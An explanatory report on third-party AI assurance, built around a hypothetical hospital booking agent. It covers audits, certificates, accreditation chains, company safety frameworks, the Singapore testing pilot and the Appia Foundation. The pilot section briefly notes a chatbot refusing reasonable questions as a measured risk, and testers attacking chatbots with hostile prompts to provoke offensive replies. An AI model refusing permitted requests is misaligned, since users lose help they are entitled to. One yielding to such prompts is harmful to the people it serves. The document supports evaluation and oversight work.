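# Shared assurance for AI systems: third-party audit, certification and insurer evaluation

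## What are AI audits, certificates and insurer evaluations?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system or company meets stated expectations. Audits, certificates and insurers' evaluations are three of its forms. In an audit, someone examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A certificate is a third party's formal statement, for a stated scope and period, that a product, system or organisation meets requirements. Insurers evaluate AI for the narrower purpose of underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price.

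People who depend on an AI system can seldom look inside it. Buyers of food, plane tickets and company shares have the same difficulty, but inspectors, certifiers and auditors do much of the checking for them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. A market for AI assurance is nevertheless forming. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market and describes the quality of what they sell as unclear.

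Standards bodies use a broader term, conformity assessment, for any procedure that shows whether something meets specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection, audit and certification, and can apply to a product, a person, a claim or an organisation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, defines the term. It also classifies assessors by their stake in what they assess. A first party provides the thing it assesses, a second party uses it or may buy it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

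### One hospital, five kinds of evidence

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent, an AI system that can take actions, such as using software tools, as well as produce text. The agent answers the phone, checks who is calling, and books, moves or cancels appointments. The vendor that sells the agent runs it on a language model rented from a large AI developer. This example is invented, but similar products are on sale. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reported that Amazon's Connect Health can now manage patients' incoming calls on its own. Hospitals have reasons to hesitate, because the agent might cancel the wrong person's operation, read private details to a stranger, or offer a caller with chest pain a slot in three weeks. Hughes (2026), in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, reported that when the booking company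 opened its service to AI agents, its chief executive called this a "contrarian move" in an industry still wary of them.

The vendor can start with an internal review. Its own staff can read the code, call logs and complaints, which is more than most outsiders see, and give management a list of things to fix. Some companies assign this work to an internal audit department that reports directly to the board. Even so, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outsiders may regard the result as "marking one's own homework". Hiring a consultant does not solve this problem, because under the ISO/IEC vocabulary a consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party work. The hospital could run its own checks before buying, and it has good reason to be strict. But those checks are second-party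 work, and the next hospital would have to run its own.

A third-party test yields a measurement. Say a testing firm places 2,000 simulated calls and the agent handles 1,960 of them correctly, or 98%. The tester can judge whether 98% is good enough only if somebody has set a threshold. If the hospital takes 500 calls a day and the same error rate holds, ten calls a day will go wrong, and the average does not show whether those errors are wrong appointment dates or a missed heart attack. The score also depends on which calls the tester simulates. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on a Singapore-led pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI, in healthcare and other industries, with 16 testing firms. The participants mostly relied on test data specific to each use, and rarely used off-the-shelf test sets except to check for harmful content in public-facing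 products. Specific test data suits the hospital, which wants to test the agent on calls like its own, but is less useful for comparing vendors' scores.

An auditor begins with requirements set before the audit. For example, the agent must hand the call to a human whenever a caller describes an emergency, and staff must look into each failed handover within a working day. The auditor then samples call logs, reads incident records, interviews the people on duty and perhaps orders tests. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as the vendor's promise to delete recordings after 30 days, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a property, such as how often the identity check fails. An audit can include both. Finally, the auditor reports how far the evidence shows that each requirement is met. The report will probably leave out anything the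 requirements omit, which readers tend to forget. In financial auditing, the resulting confusion is called the "expectations gap": the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors work to a more limited mandate. Patients who hear that the booking agent "passed an audit" could easily think it is safe.

Certification turns such findings into a formal statement. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page from the former international association of accreditation bodies, defines it as a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". The hospital might receive a single page with the vendor's name, the standard, the scope and an expiry date. The page is attractive because it takes only a minute to check. However, it does not show whether the vendor passed comfortably or barely, and a hurried buyer may miss that its scope covers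 the vendor's management procedures and not the agent.

The insurer's evaluation differs from the others because the insurer has its own money at stake. An underwriter might ask how often the agent could cause a claim, how large the claim could be, and whether the contract makes the hospital or the vendor pay. Test results and certificates can inform the answers. The insurer then sets a price with conditions, adds an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy), or refuses cover. Some harms hardly affect this decision because they may never lead to a claim, such as harm to elderly patients who give up on the agent and stop booking check-ups.

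### Where audit ends and assurance begins

These terms do not have settled meanings. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University paper that also presents and tries out a prototype assurance process, borrows a distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting. On its account, an audit concerns an AI system's outcomes, mostly takes place after deployment, and is punitive in spirit because it aims to establish what is wrong and which rules the system breaks. Assurance covers the process of building the system as well as its outcomes. It runs throughout the system's life, and assessors work with the people involved to improve the system. The paper treats audit as one large part of assurance.

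In the hospital, an audit in this narrow sense would check the live agent's bookings against the rules. An assurance team would have started work earlier, while the vendor was still deciding which calls to automate, and would have talked to schedulers and patients as well as engineers.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance, and say they chose their own usage to encourage improvement over fault-finding. The broader usage is well established. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, audits routinely cover processes and management systems, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover a company's decision-making and continue after release. The meaning of "third party" also varies. Kim and colleagues use it for people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include another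 department of the same company, which ISO/IEC would class as a first party. A hospital that sees "independent third-party audit" in a sales brochure therefore still has to ask who did the work and what they examined.

### The model, the deployed system and the organisation

A model assessment examines the rented language model by itself: what it can do, how reliably it refuses harmful requests, and how easily a hostile user can get it to break its rules. The findings matter to every product that runs on the model, so one good assessment can serve thousands of buyers, but it does not cover the hospital's calendar.

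The deployed system is the model together with the vendor's instructions to it, the identity check, the link to the calendar and the staff who take over difficult calls. Any of the other parts can fail even when the model works correctly. The AI Verify Foundation points out that connecting a model to existing data, processes and systems adds potential points of failure, so its pilot tested whole applications. An assessment of the organisation examines people and procedures, such as who at the vendor approves updates, who reads complaints and who has the authority to switch the agent off outside working hours.

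Gomez and colleagues draw a related distinction for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. They separate audits of the model's behaviour, of the monitoring, access controls and incident response around it, and of governance. They judge, from reasoning rather than measurement, that findings about the model go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways to trick models, and that findings about governance last longest. They also warn that governance audits can fail to reflect the actual state of the technical systems. They cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on file in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them.

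The underlying mistake is to treat an assessment of one part as enough to judge the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". The hospital would make this mistake if it concluded that the booking agent must be safe because the model did well in safety tests, or that the agent must be accurate because the vendor's procedures are tidy.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. Otherwise the vendor's auditor has to take the model developer's statements on trust. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have an interest in more auditing. Their argument holds regardless, because the vendor cannot inspect the inside of a model that it only rents. If the developer replaces that model next month, the 98%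 figure applies to an agent that the hospital no longer has.

### The chain of trust

The hospital cannot repeat the assessor's work, so it has to trust the assessor. Standards bodies have a long-standing arrangement to make that trust reasonable. A standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods. An assessor checks the vendor against the standard, and an accreditation body checks the assessor. The hospital, its insurer or a regulator then relies on the result.

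Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that an assessor is competent and impartial. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry that cites the ISO/IEC vocabulary, adds that the assessor must operate consistently. In Britain the accreditor is UKAS, the national accreditation service. National bodies in the European recognition agreement are regularly evaluated by their peers, according to European Accreditation's *What is accreditation?*. Assessors under the EU system can apply only to these national bodies, which prevents rival accreditation systems. A single organisation has managed worldwide mutual recognition since 1 January 2026, on the principle of "accredited once, accepted everywhere", according to UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

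Not every accreditor belongs to this structure. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an accreditation body can draw its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of a certification scheme. When a certificate says "accredited", it is therefore worth checking who the accreditor is.

Much of the chain is still incomplete for AI. The UK government found in September 2025 that technical standards for AI were still developing, so it was unclear what standards AI systems or their assessors should meet. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. UKAS was running a pilot to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. In the United States, NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a chapter of a report by a federal telecommunications agency, recommends professional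 standards and outside oversight for AI auditors, and relays a warning that the companies that pay auditors can "capture" them. It also records a concern that strict credentials would shrink an already small supply of evaluators.

Even a complete chain only covers what the standard requires. If the standard has no requirement about emergency calls, a competent, accredited assessor can correctly certify the hospital's agent, but the certificate will give no assurance that the agent responds properly to a caller with chest pain.

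### What each user needs from the result

Four different readers of the testing firm's 98% figure would each need more information. A regulator needs proof of compliance with a particular rule. If the law required the agent to hand over every emergency call, an average across all calls wouldn't show whether it did. The regulator would want separate results for emergency calls, along with evidence that the tested version is the one in use.

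The insurer needs to know the likely losses. An error rate is of little use until someone estimates what the errors cost, because 40 wrong appointment times may cost less than one disclosed medical record. Brundage and colleagues expect audits of underlying models to help insurers see risks they otherwise could not, and to give them a reason to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models.

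Buyers need to be able to compare agents. If a rival agent scores 97%, it might be worse, or its tester might have used harder calls, and the hospital cannot tell which unless both testers used the same method. A shared assessment would also spare each hospital the cost of its own investigation, which matters most to hospitals without AI specialists. It could also help in court, since the standard of care for using AI remains unsettled and a hospital may have to show that it took reasonable precautions.

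Brundage and colleagues doubt that one kind of audit can serve all these purposes. A single standard of depth would be too weak for the highest-stakes cases or too burdensome for the rest, so they propose assurance levels that indicate how much confidence an assessment justifies, given the assessor's access and the depth of the work. They also propose a common structure for audit reports, covering the scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and everyone else a summary or redacted version.

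The public therefore sees the least evidence and needs a conclusion it can read and trust. According to the UK government, who provides the assurance matters to the public as much as the process does. A patient calling to book a scan will read a sentence or two at most. That text has to name an assessor the patient has some reason to believe and state plainly what the assessor did not examine.

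## Why do separate frameworks make trustworthiness hard to show?

A hospital can hardly compare two AI booking agents that were tested on different calls, and comparing whole companies is harder still. Each company decides which risks to track, how much of a dangerous ability is too much, which tests to run and which results to publish. Even if two companies make these choices in good faith, readers may have no results they can compare. Outsiders who want to investigate further usually have to negotiate access with the company they are assessing.

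### Two developers, one risk

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are company policies on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both cover the danger that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

Anthropic sets two thresholds for this danger. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds.

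OpenAI grades models instead, with levels such as High and Critical. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI says it worries that models might "help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats" or assist highly skilled actors. Its High level concerns help for novices, but according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the wording leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly" is just as vague. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% has tripled it, and the company's own staff decide whether that counts. The two thresholds sound alike, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether a model that crosses one would also cross the other.

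The published evidence differs too. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models, with test results, safeguards and its view of the remaining risk. It can redact the public version but must disclose that each redaction exists. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough. A full external review is compulsory only if Anthropic's oversight trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and has redactions that stop readers from judging its conclusions for themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, covers a single model and a different risk. It explains that OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model to be placed there, because with suitable tools and access Astra can find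 new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every stage.

OpenAI grades the risk of cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for them, so a buyer comparing how the two developers handle that risk has no matching threshold to use. Anthropic may not be neglecting the risk, since it says it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other concerns elsewhere. OpenAI has also narrowed its list. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must now meet five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, saying it did not fit the criteria, a decision Zvi Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

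Even a single company's framework changes over time. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) explains that it reworded the AI research threshold in April because readers could take it to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for new weapons. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also changing its framework. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

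### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the commercial effect of this kind of uncertainty, using second-hand cars as his example. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and the price falls with it.

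The same thing could happen to the vendors of booking agents. In an invented example, a careful vendor's agent is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs $85,000 to provide, while a careless vendor's agent is worth $60,000 and costs $50,000. If the hospital could recognise the careful vendor, it might pay $92,000, and both would gain. If it can't, and half the vendors are careful, it will pay at most the average value of $80,000. That is less than the careful vendor's costs, so careful vendors cut corners or leave. The hospital then comes to expect careless agents and pays no more than $60,000. On these figures, careful vendors can stay in business only if they make up at least five-eighths of the market, the share at which the average value reaches $85,000.

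A seal of approval could save the trade if it cost the careful vendor less than $15,000 a year and careless vendors could not get it. The second condition is harder to meet. Fathom, an organisation that promotes shared AI assurance, interviewed the investor Dave Garland for *The Missing Layer*. He dismisses badges as marketing when a compliance firm awards them after rubber-stamping a limited demonstration.

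Real buyers can learn more than the buyers in Akerlof's model. The hospital can run a trial, phone other customers or insist that the vendor pay for any damage, and a vendor with a reputation to protect has reason to take care. But these checks mostly catch faults that appear early and often, such as double bookings. Buyers learn little from them about the risk of a rare disaster, where care matters most. Akerlof also assumes that buyers value quality, but a buyer who will not bear the harm may not pay to prevent it, even with perfect information.

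In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published by the Digital Trust Council in July, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply the lemons argument to AI and propose independent certification as the remedy. They argue that a company can't charge extra for safety teams or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) when customers can't see the difference. They scored ten existing instruments, from laws to technical benchmarks, and judged that six gave the market no signal. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer scheme, was rated "strong". The scores are their own judgements, based on published documents. Including ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, among the six looks harsh, because a company can show its certificate to customers.

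The evidence on investors comes from 56 people working in venture capital who answered a survey. Nearly three-quarters of them (73%) thought that a company that handles AI more responsibly would probably do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% (about eight people) rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. Reframe Venture, one of the groups behind the survey, appealed for replies in its newsletter and hoped for 100. Investors who volunteer for such a survey probably care more about responsible AI than their colleagues do, so the 73% is likely to be too high for the industry as a whole, and the shortage of expertise may well be worse outside this group. The 73% also reflects what these investors expect rather than how companies with stronger practices have performed.

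### Does candour cost more than silence?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that companies can hurt themselves by publishing more about their systems, even though this is an obvious way to show trustworthiness. They say that a company that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak, while a rival that says little avoids that risk. They base this on reasoning and earlier literature, and do not count how many companies lost sales or lawsuits because they were candid.

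Buyers of AI often cannot check what companies publish or notice what a silent company has left out. Voluntary disclosures are mostly unverified, and without a common list of questions a gap is easy to miss. Economic theory suggests that if buyers could do both, companies would face pressure to disclose. Buyers who know that any company with good news would publish it will treat silence as bad news. Once the best companies disclose, the next best look suspicious unless they follow, and the pressure spreads down the market.

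The largest developers have also disclosed unfavourable findings about themselves, which counts against a strong version of the claim. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was finding it harder to confidently rule out its AI research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In 2024 it listed its own lapses, including tests that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. OpenAI itself announced Astra's Critical grade. Perhaps these companies can make such admissions because customers want their models anyway. A small vendor that publishes a 2% error rate might lose the hospital's contract to a rival that publishes nothing.

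The legal exposure comes mainly from risks that a company has documented but not addressed, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe as especially damaging. A record of a fault that the vendor found and fixed might instead help it show reasonable care. So the claim holds best for a small company that admits a fault it has yet to fix, in a market where its rivals can stay silent. If every vendor had to answer the same questions, the rivals would lose most of the advantage of staying silent.

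### Why companies buy little outside assurance

A careful company could pay an independent assessor to vouch for it, but few do. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, studied why. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* summarises four reasons: regulators have not made their expectations clear, companies know little about what outside assurance offers, they fear exposing proprietary systems, and they know little about the risks of new systems. A companion summary, Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, adds fragmented regulation, which differing state laws make worse in the United States.

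The lemons problem also applies to assessors, because customers cannot easily judge their quality. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". In *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, Partnership on AI expects demand to grow as assessors improve, but assessors need steady demand before they can invest in quality. Partnership on AI concludes that regulation, liability or market expectations have to create the demand.

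At a workshop that Partnership on AI co-hosted in Glasgow in March 2026, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. When asked which actions were most promising, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, through registers of AI uses and incident reporting. Attendees at an AI standards summit are not a neutral sample, since many of them sell, study or promote assurance. Assessors said that clients request monitoring after release less than any other service, though Pratt considers it essential. Their claim is easier to believe because it runs against their commercial interest.

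Access is a problem even when a developer welcomes scrutiny. Partnership on AI reports that assessors often struggle to get the systems and documents they need. Anthropic picks its own external reviewers, subject to approval by its oversight trust, and requires them to keep confidential details secret, though they can publish their criticisms. A reviewer who worked for two developers under similar terms might be unable to publish the details needed to compare the two reviews.

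Fathom's interviews suggest that the lack of a shared framework causes problems for everyone involved. Companies that use AI build their own methods largely from scratch, assessors struggle to grow because their work is irregular and unstandardised, and insurers lack the outside data they use to price other risks. The assessor Rumman Chowdhury says of her clients, "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good." This probably makes each evaluation more relevant to the client, but two clients' results may be based on different definitions of "good".

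### Singapore's tailored tests

The Singapore pilot shows why it is hard to arrange a single test for everyone that would remove this difficulty. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the 17 applications, almost all of which were already in use. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served the public. They included a fact-checker for scams, an assistant for rewriting computer code and a hospital tool for summarising medical reports. Each deployer named the risks that worried it most, and its testing firm then looked for a suitable measure. Most deployers worried about inaccurate or incomplete output, but they needed different measures even when their products looked alike.

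| Application | Risk | What the tester measured |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport's visitor chatbot | Refusing reasonable questions | Share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered |
| Synapxe's public health assistant | Unsafe content | How well it blocked requests outside its policy |
| MIND Interview's candidate screening tool | Unfair bias | Impact ratios, which compare outcomes by sex and race |
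| Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether key names, dates and amounts were present and correct |

Refusals affect the scores in the first two rows in opposite ways. If engineers made both chatbots refuse more often, the health assistant would probably score better and the airport's chatbot would score worse. Ranking chatbots by refusal rate would therefore mislead buyers of either one.

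AI Verify Foundation gives three reasons why participants struggled to decide what to test. The list of possible risks is long and keeps changing. Many of the tasks had not been automated before, so there were few precedents for what a good result looks like. And the systems produced free text, which is harder to mark than a number. A standard score for summaries might weight every fact equally, but a summary of a colonoscopy report that gets the number of polyps wrong may be useless even if the rest is accurate. Thirteen of the 17 participants also had trouble finding the right test data.

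The pilot's organisers did not ask to see the test results, so they could not say whether the tailored tests predicted failures in use. They also did not check whether two firms would reach the same verdict on one application. Changi Airport had two testers, but one attacked the chatbot with hostile prompts while the other simulated ordinary and unusual visitors. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants wanted future standards to achieve "same system, two testers = same outcome", and some called for accreditation of testers. Testing firms would gain business from such standards and accreditation, but buyers have just as much reason to want them.

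### Useful variety and needless variety

Different uses are one reason to let companies use their own frameworks. Another is that evaluation methods are immature. Fathom admits that in many areas nobody yet knows how to measure systems that can give different answers to the same question. A common standard adopted now could lock in a bad test and give companies a reason to perform well on it. Transformer's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* describes this problem with public leaderboards, where some developers train models for the test and the models score well but perform poorly in normal use.

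Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, shows how quickly a precise rule can become outdated. It called for tests every three months and mentioned a safety margin equivalent to scaling a model up sixfold. A year later the company lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one encouraged rushed, lower-quality testing, and acknowledged that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. Anthropic could correct its own policy within a year, but if the whole industry had adopted those rules, a committee would have had to agree on the correction, and every developer might have gone on reporting a margin that none of them could measure.

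These are good arguments against one compulsory test for everyone, but much weaker ones for private definitions. Pratt reports support at the summit for standards that govern how assessors carry out an evaluation, because these would adapt better than a fixed list of tests. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* argues that risks are easier to assess once the use is known, but that test methods still need standardising if results are to be valid and consistent. Fathom wants common minimum criteria for what an evaluation must address, with room for more depth where the use requires it.

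Assessments can differ because of the system, its users or the possible harm. The polyp count matters only in a hospital. A testing firm tried to make a Malaysian customer-service chatbot give religiously and racially offensive replies because its users would be Malaysian. The depth of an assessment can vary for the same reasons. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai health system, told Fathom that outside auditors for every use would be unworkable, but that they become almost standard for high-risk decisions. Making these assessments uniform would discard information that buyers need.

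Other differences lack such a justification. AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard "faithfulness" score can mean either that the source material supports an answer or merely that nothing in the source contradicts it. An invented detail could fail the first test but pass the second. Two vendors of the same kind of tool could therefore both report 95% faithfulness and mean different things, which helps neither patients nor hospitals. It is equally unhelpful when a weapons threshold doesn't state the share of novices involved, or when a score is reported without the version of the system tested.

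The missing cyber row is harder to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell general-purpose models that can write code, so a difference in their products is unlikely to be the reason. They may disagree about which dangers belong in a policy on catastrophic risk. A common standard need not settle that disagreement, but it could require each company to say whether it has set a cyber threshold and, if it hasn't, to explain why.

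## What must be shared before two assessments can be compared?

Two assessments are comparable when a difference between their results reflects a difference between the systems. They therefore need to share the same scope, criteria, test method, pass mark, assessor competence and reporting format.

### Six ways to misread two results

Suppose a hospital is comparing two booking agents that have each passed an assessment. One assessor examined the whole agent, including the identity check and the link to the calendar. The other examined only the conversation with the caller, leaving out the parts that might cancel the wrong person's operation. The second assessment covers less, but the hospital will not notice unless it reads the scope.

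Agents that look equal under one criterion can be unequal under another. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 simulated calls are emergencies. One agent mishandles 20 emergencies and 20 routine calls, while another handles every emergency correctly and gets 40 routine calls wrong. Both score 98% under a criterion that counts only correct calls, but the first agent fails badly under one that requires a handover in every emergency.

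The test method includes much more than the choice of questions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its access to tools, the software that runs the test, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Most of these matter for a booking agent too. An agent allowed to retry a failed booking three times will outscore the same agent allowed only one attempt.

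Without a shared pass mark, the assessed organisation decides what counts as good enough. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose risk-scoring algorithm helped it wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so no outside limit forced a correction before the harm built up. American employment law has had such a standard since 1978, when federal guidelines specified how to compare pass rates between groups of job applicants and what gap counts as a problem. The guidelines were written for paper-and-pencil tests and are a poor fit for the AI hiring tools to which employers must now apply them. Someone therefore has to keep a shared pass mark up to date.

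Assessors also need similar competence. If a caller mentions jaw pain and the agent offers an appointment in three weeks, a software tester might pass the call, while a nurse would recognise a possible heart attack and fail the call.

The last condition, a common reporting format, can make up for the absence of some of the others. If two assessors ran the same test with different pass marks, a reader who has both scores can ignore the pass marks. But the reports have to include enough detail, including the number of calls tested, for readers to judge whether a difference in scores is meaningful. A score of 98% on 200 calls has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so it does not show that an agent is better than one that scored 97% on 2,000 calls.

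### What the same label can be worth

Two assessors who use the same criteria can still differ in how often they pass a system that should fail. Suppose 60 of every 100 booking agents meet a criterion and 40 do not. Two assessors issue certificates with the same wording, and each passes 95% of the agents that meet the criterion. The strict assessor also passes 10% of the agents that do not meet it, and the lenient one passes 60% of them.

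| Per 100 agents | Strict certificate | Lenient certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agents that pass | 57 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Failing agents that pass | 4 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| All agents that pass | 61 | 81 |
| Chance that a certified agent is sound | 57 ÷ 61, about 93% | 57 ÷ 81, about 70% |

A hospital that picked an agent at random would get a good one 60% of the time. Picking one with the lenient certificate raises that to only 70%. Both certifiers could truthfully advertise that they recognise 95% of good agents, because they differ only in how many bad agents they certify.

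A certificate's value also depends on who applies for it. If only 20 of every 100 agents were sound, the strict certificate would pass 19 of them along with 8 failing agents, so a certified agent would be sound about 70% of the time, the same as under the lenient certificate in the better market. Vendors can also choose their certifier, and those with failing agents have the most to gain from the lenient one. In an extreme case in the better market, where vendors with sound agents split evenly between the two certifiers and all those with failing agents go to the lenient one, a leniently certified agent is sound only 54% of the time, which is worse than a random pick from that whole market.

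Buyers can seldom find out how often a certifier passes bad systems. One way to measure this would be to send assessors systems with known faults, without telling them about the faults. Comparing two assessors' verdicts would be cheaper, and participants in Singapore's pilot wanted testers to agree, but two equally lenient assessors would agree even when both were passing bad systems.

### The Appia Foundation

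On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation, a new body to write shared criteria for AI assessments. It has 13 initial members, which do not include Anthropic. Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply chips, computing platforms or models. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their industries. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia works on AI compliance, and Armilla AI is an insurer.

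Appia plans to translate existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, into two layers of specifications that an assessor can check, rather than replace them. The "Requirements and Guidance" layer covers what an organisation has to do, and the "Assessment Enablement" layer covers how an assessor evaluates whether it has done so. In a hypothetical example, a standard might require vendors to manage risk throughout a system's life. A first-layer specification could then require them to investigate every failed handover within a working day, and a second-layer specification could require the assessor to draw 50 failed handovers at random and check the date of each investigation.

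According to Nemko Digital (2026), the digital arm of the certifier Nemko, Appia's specifications have to define what the assessor is examining, who is responsible for which part, and what counts as good, in terms specific enough to test. If Appia succeeds, assessors will share a scope, criteria and much of a method. They could still differ in competence and strictness, so two certificates based on the same Appia specification could differ as much as the 93% and 70% in the example.

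The specifications are modular, so each company has to demonstrate only what relates to its own role and the part of the system it controls. Appia also allows what it calls "evidence pass-through". Once a supplier has shown that its component conforms, companies further along the chain can rely on that evidence instead of producing it again. Each company remains accountable for its own part and use. This could save a lot of work, because AI products tend to pass through many companies. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes a chain that includes data providers, model developers and companies that adapt models through further training.

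### One test result on its way to the hospital

Suppose the model developer gives its model 1,000 typed descriptions of medical emergencies, and the model recognises 990 of them. An assessor confirms the result, and the developer passes it to the vendor of the booking agent. The vendor has no reason to repeat the test, and it might tell the hospital that the agent runs on a model that recognises 99% of emergencies. That is true of typed descriptions, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent will recognise emergencies over the phone.

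The vendor has put the model into a different setting. Callers speak, so a speech recogniser first has to turn their words into text. Suppose it preserves the important words in 95% of emergency calls. The vendor has also instructed the model to stick to scheduling and avoid medical advice. As a result, the model sometimes carries on booking after a caller describes an emergency, and starts a handover in only 90% of the emergencies it recognises. Hospital staff pick up 90% of the handovers, because nobody covers the line at night. If these failures are independent, only 76% of emergency callers reach a human (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90), even though every company in the chain could present accurate evidence about its own part.

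Even this calculation is too optimistic to reuse, because it assumes the model still recognises 99% of emergencies in its new setting. Callers ramble, switch languages and describe symptoms less clearly than the developer's typed examples do. Two of Appia's members, Microsoft and Armilla, have acknowledged the general problem. Microsoft has released a tool that generates tests from a developer's written rules for an application. According to *New Microsoft tool lets devs spin up AI behavior tests using text* (2026), the company says broad evaluations leave a gap when an application's context, policies and tools shape how the model should behave. *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026) says that AI systems can behave differently across uses and that benchmarks rarely capture operating conditions.

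Evidence about a developer's procedures is safer to pass along the chain than evidence about a model's behaviour. If an assessor has confirmed that the developer deletes recordings after 30 days, or that two people must approve each new model version, the vendor's instructions to the model will not change that. Behaviour can change with the model version, the language, the form of input and the instructions, so evidence about it should record these conditions as they were during the test. The vendor could then compare them with its own product and retest whatever differs. Somebody also has to test the assembled agent from the caller's first words to the human's answer. A modular scheme that doesn't assign this test to anyone will miss faults that arise between the parts, even if every part conforms.

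### What Appia has left open

A white paper accompanied the launch, and the Appia Foundation answered basic questions about its plans on its website, but its members were still drafting the specifications. Nemko Digital's roadmap scheduled the full white paper and detailed specifications for August 2026, but it is unclear whether Appia met that date. The specifications are to be free to use, although some will refer to standards that other bodies publish on their own terms, so a company may need access to those too.

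Appia's steering committee has yet to decide whether Appia will develop or own certification schemes or only supply criteria to others who do. The choice matters for comparing assessments because a scheme's owner can set rules for how assessors qualify and what happens when they disagree. At launch, Appia had not yet formed an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. It has decided that conformity with its specifications will be a technical result and not proof of legal compliance, leaving regulators and courts to decide how much weight to give it.

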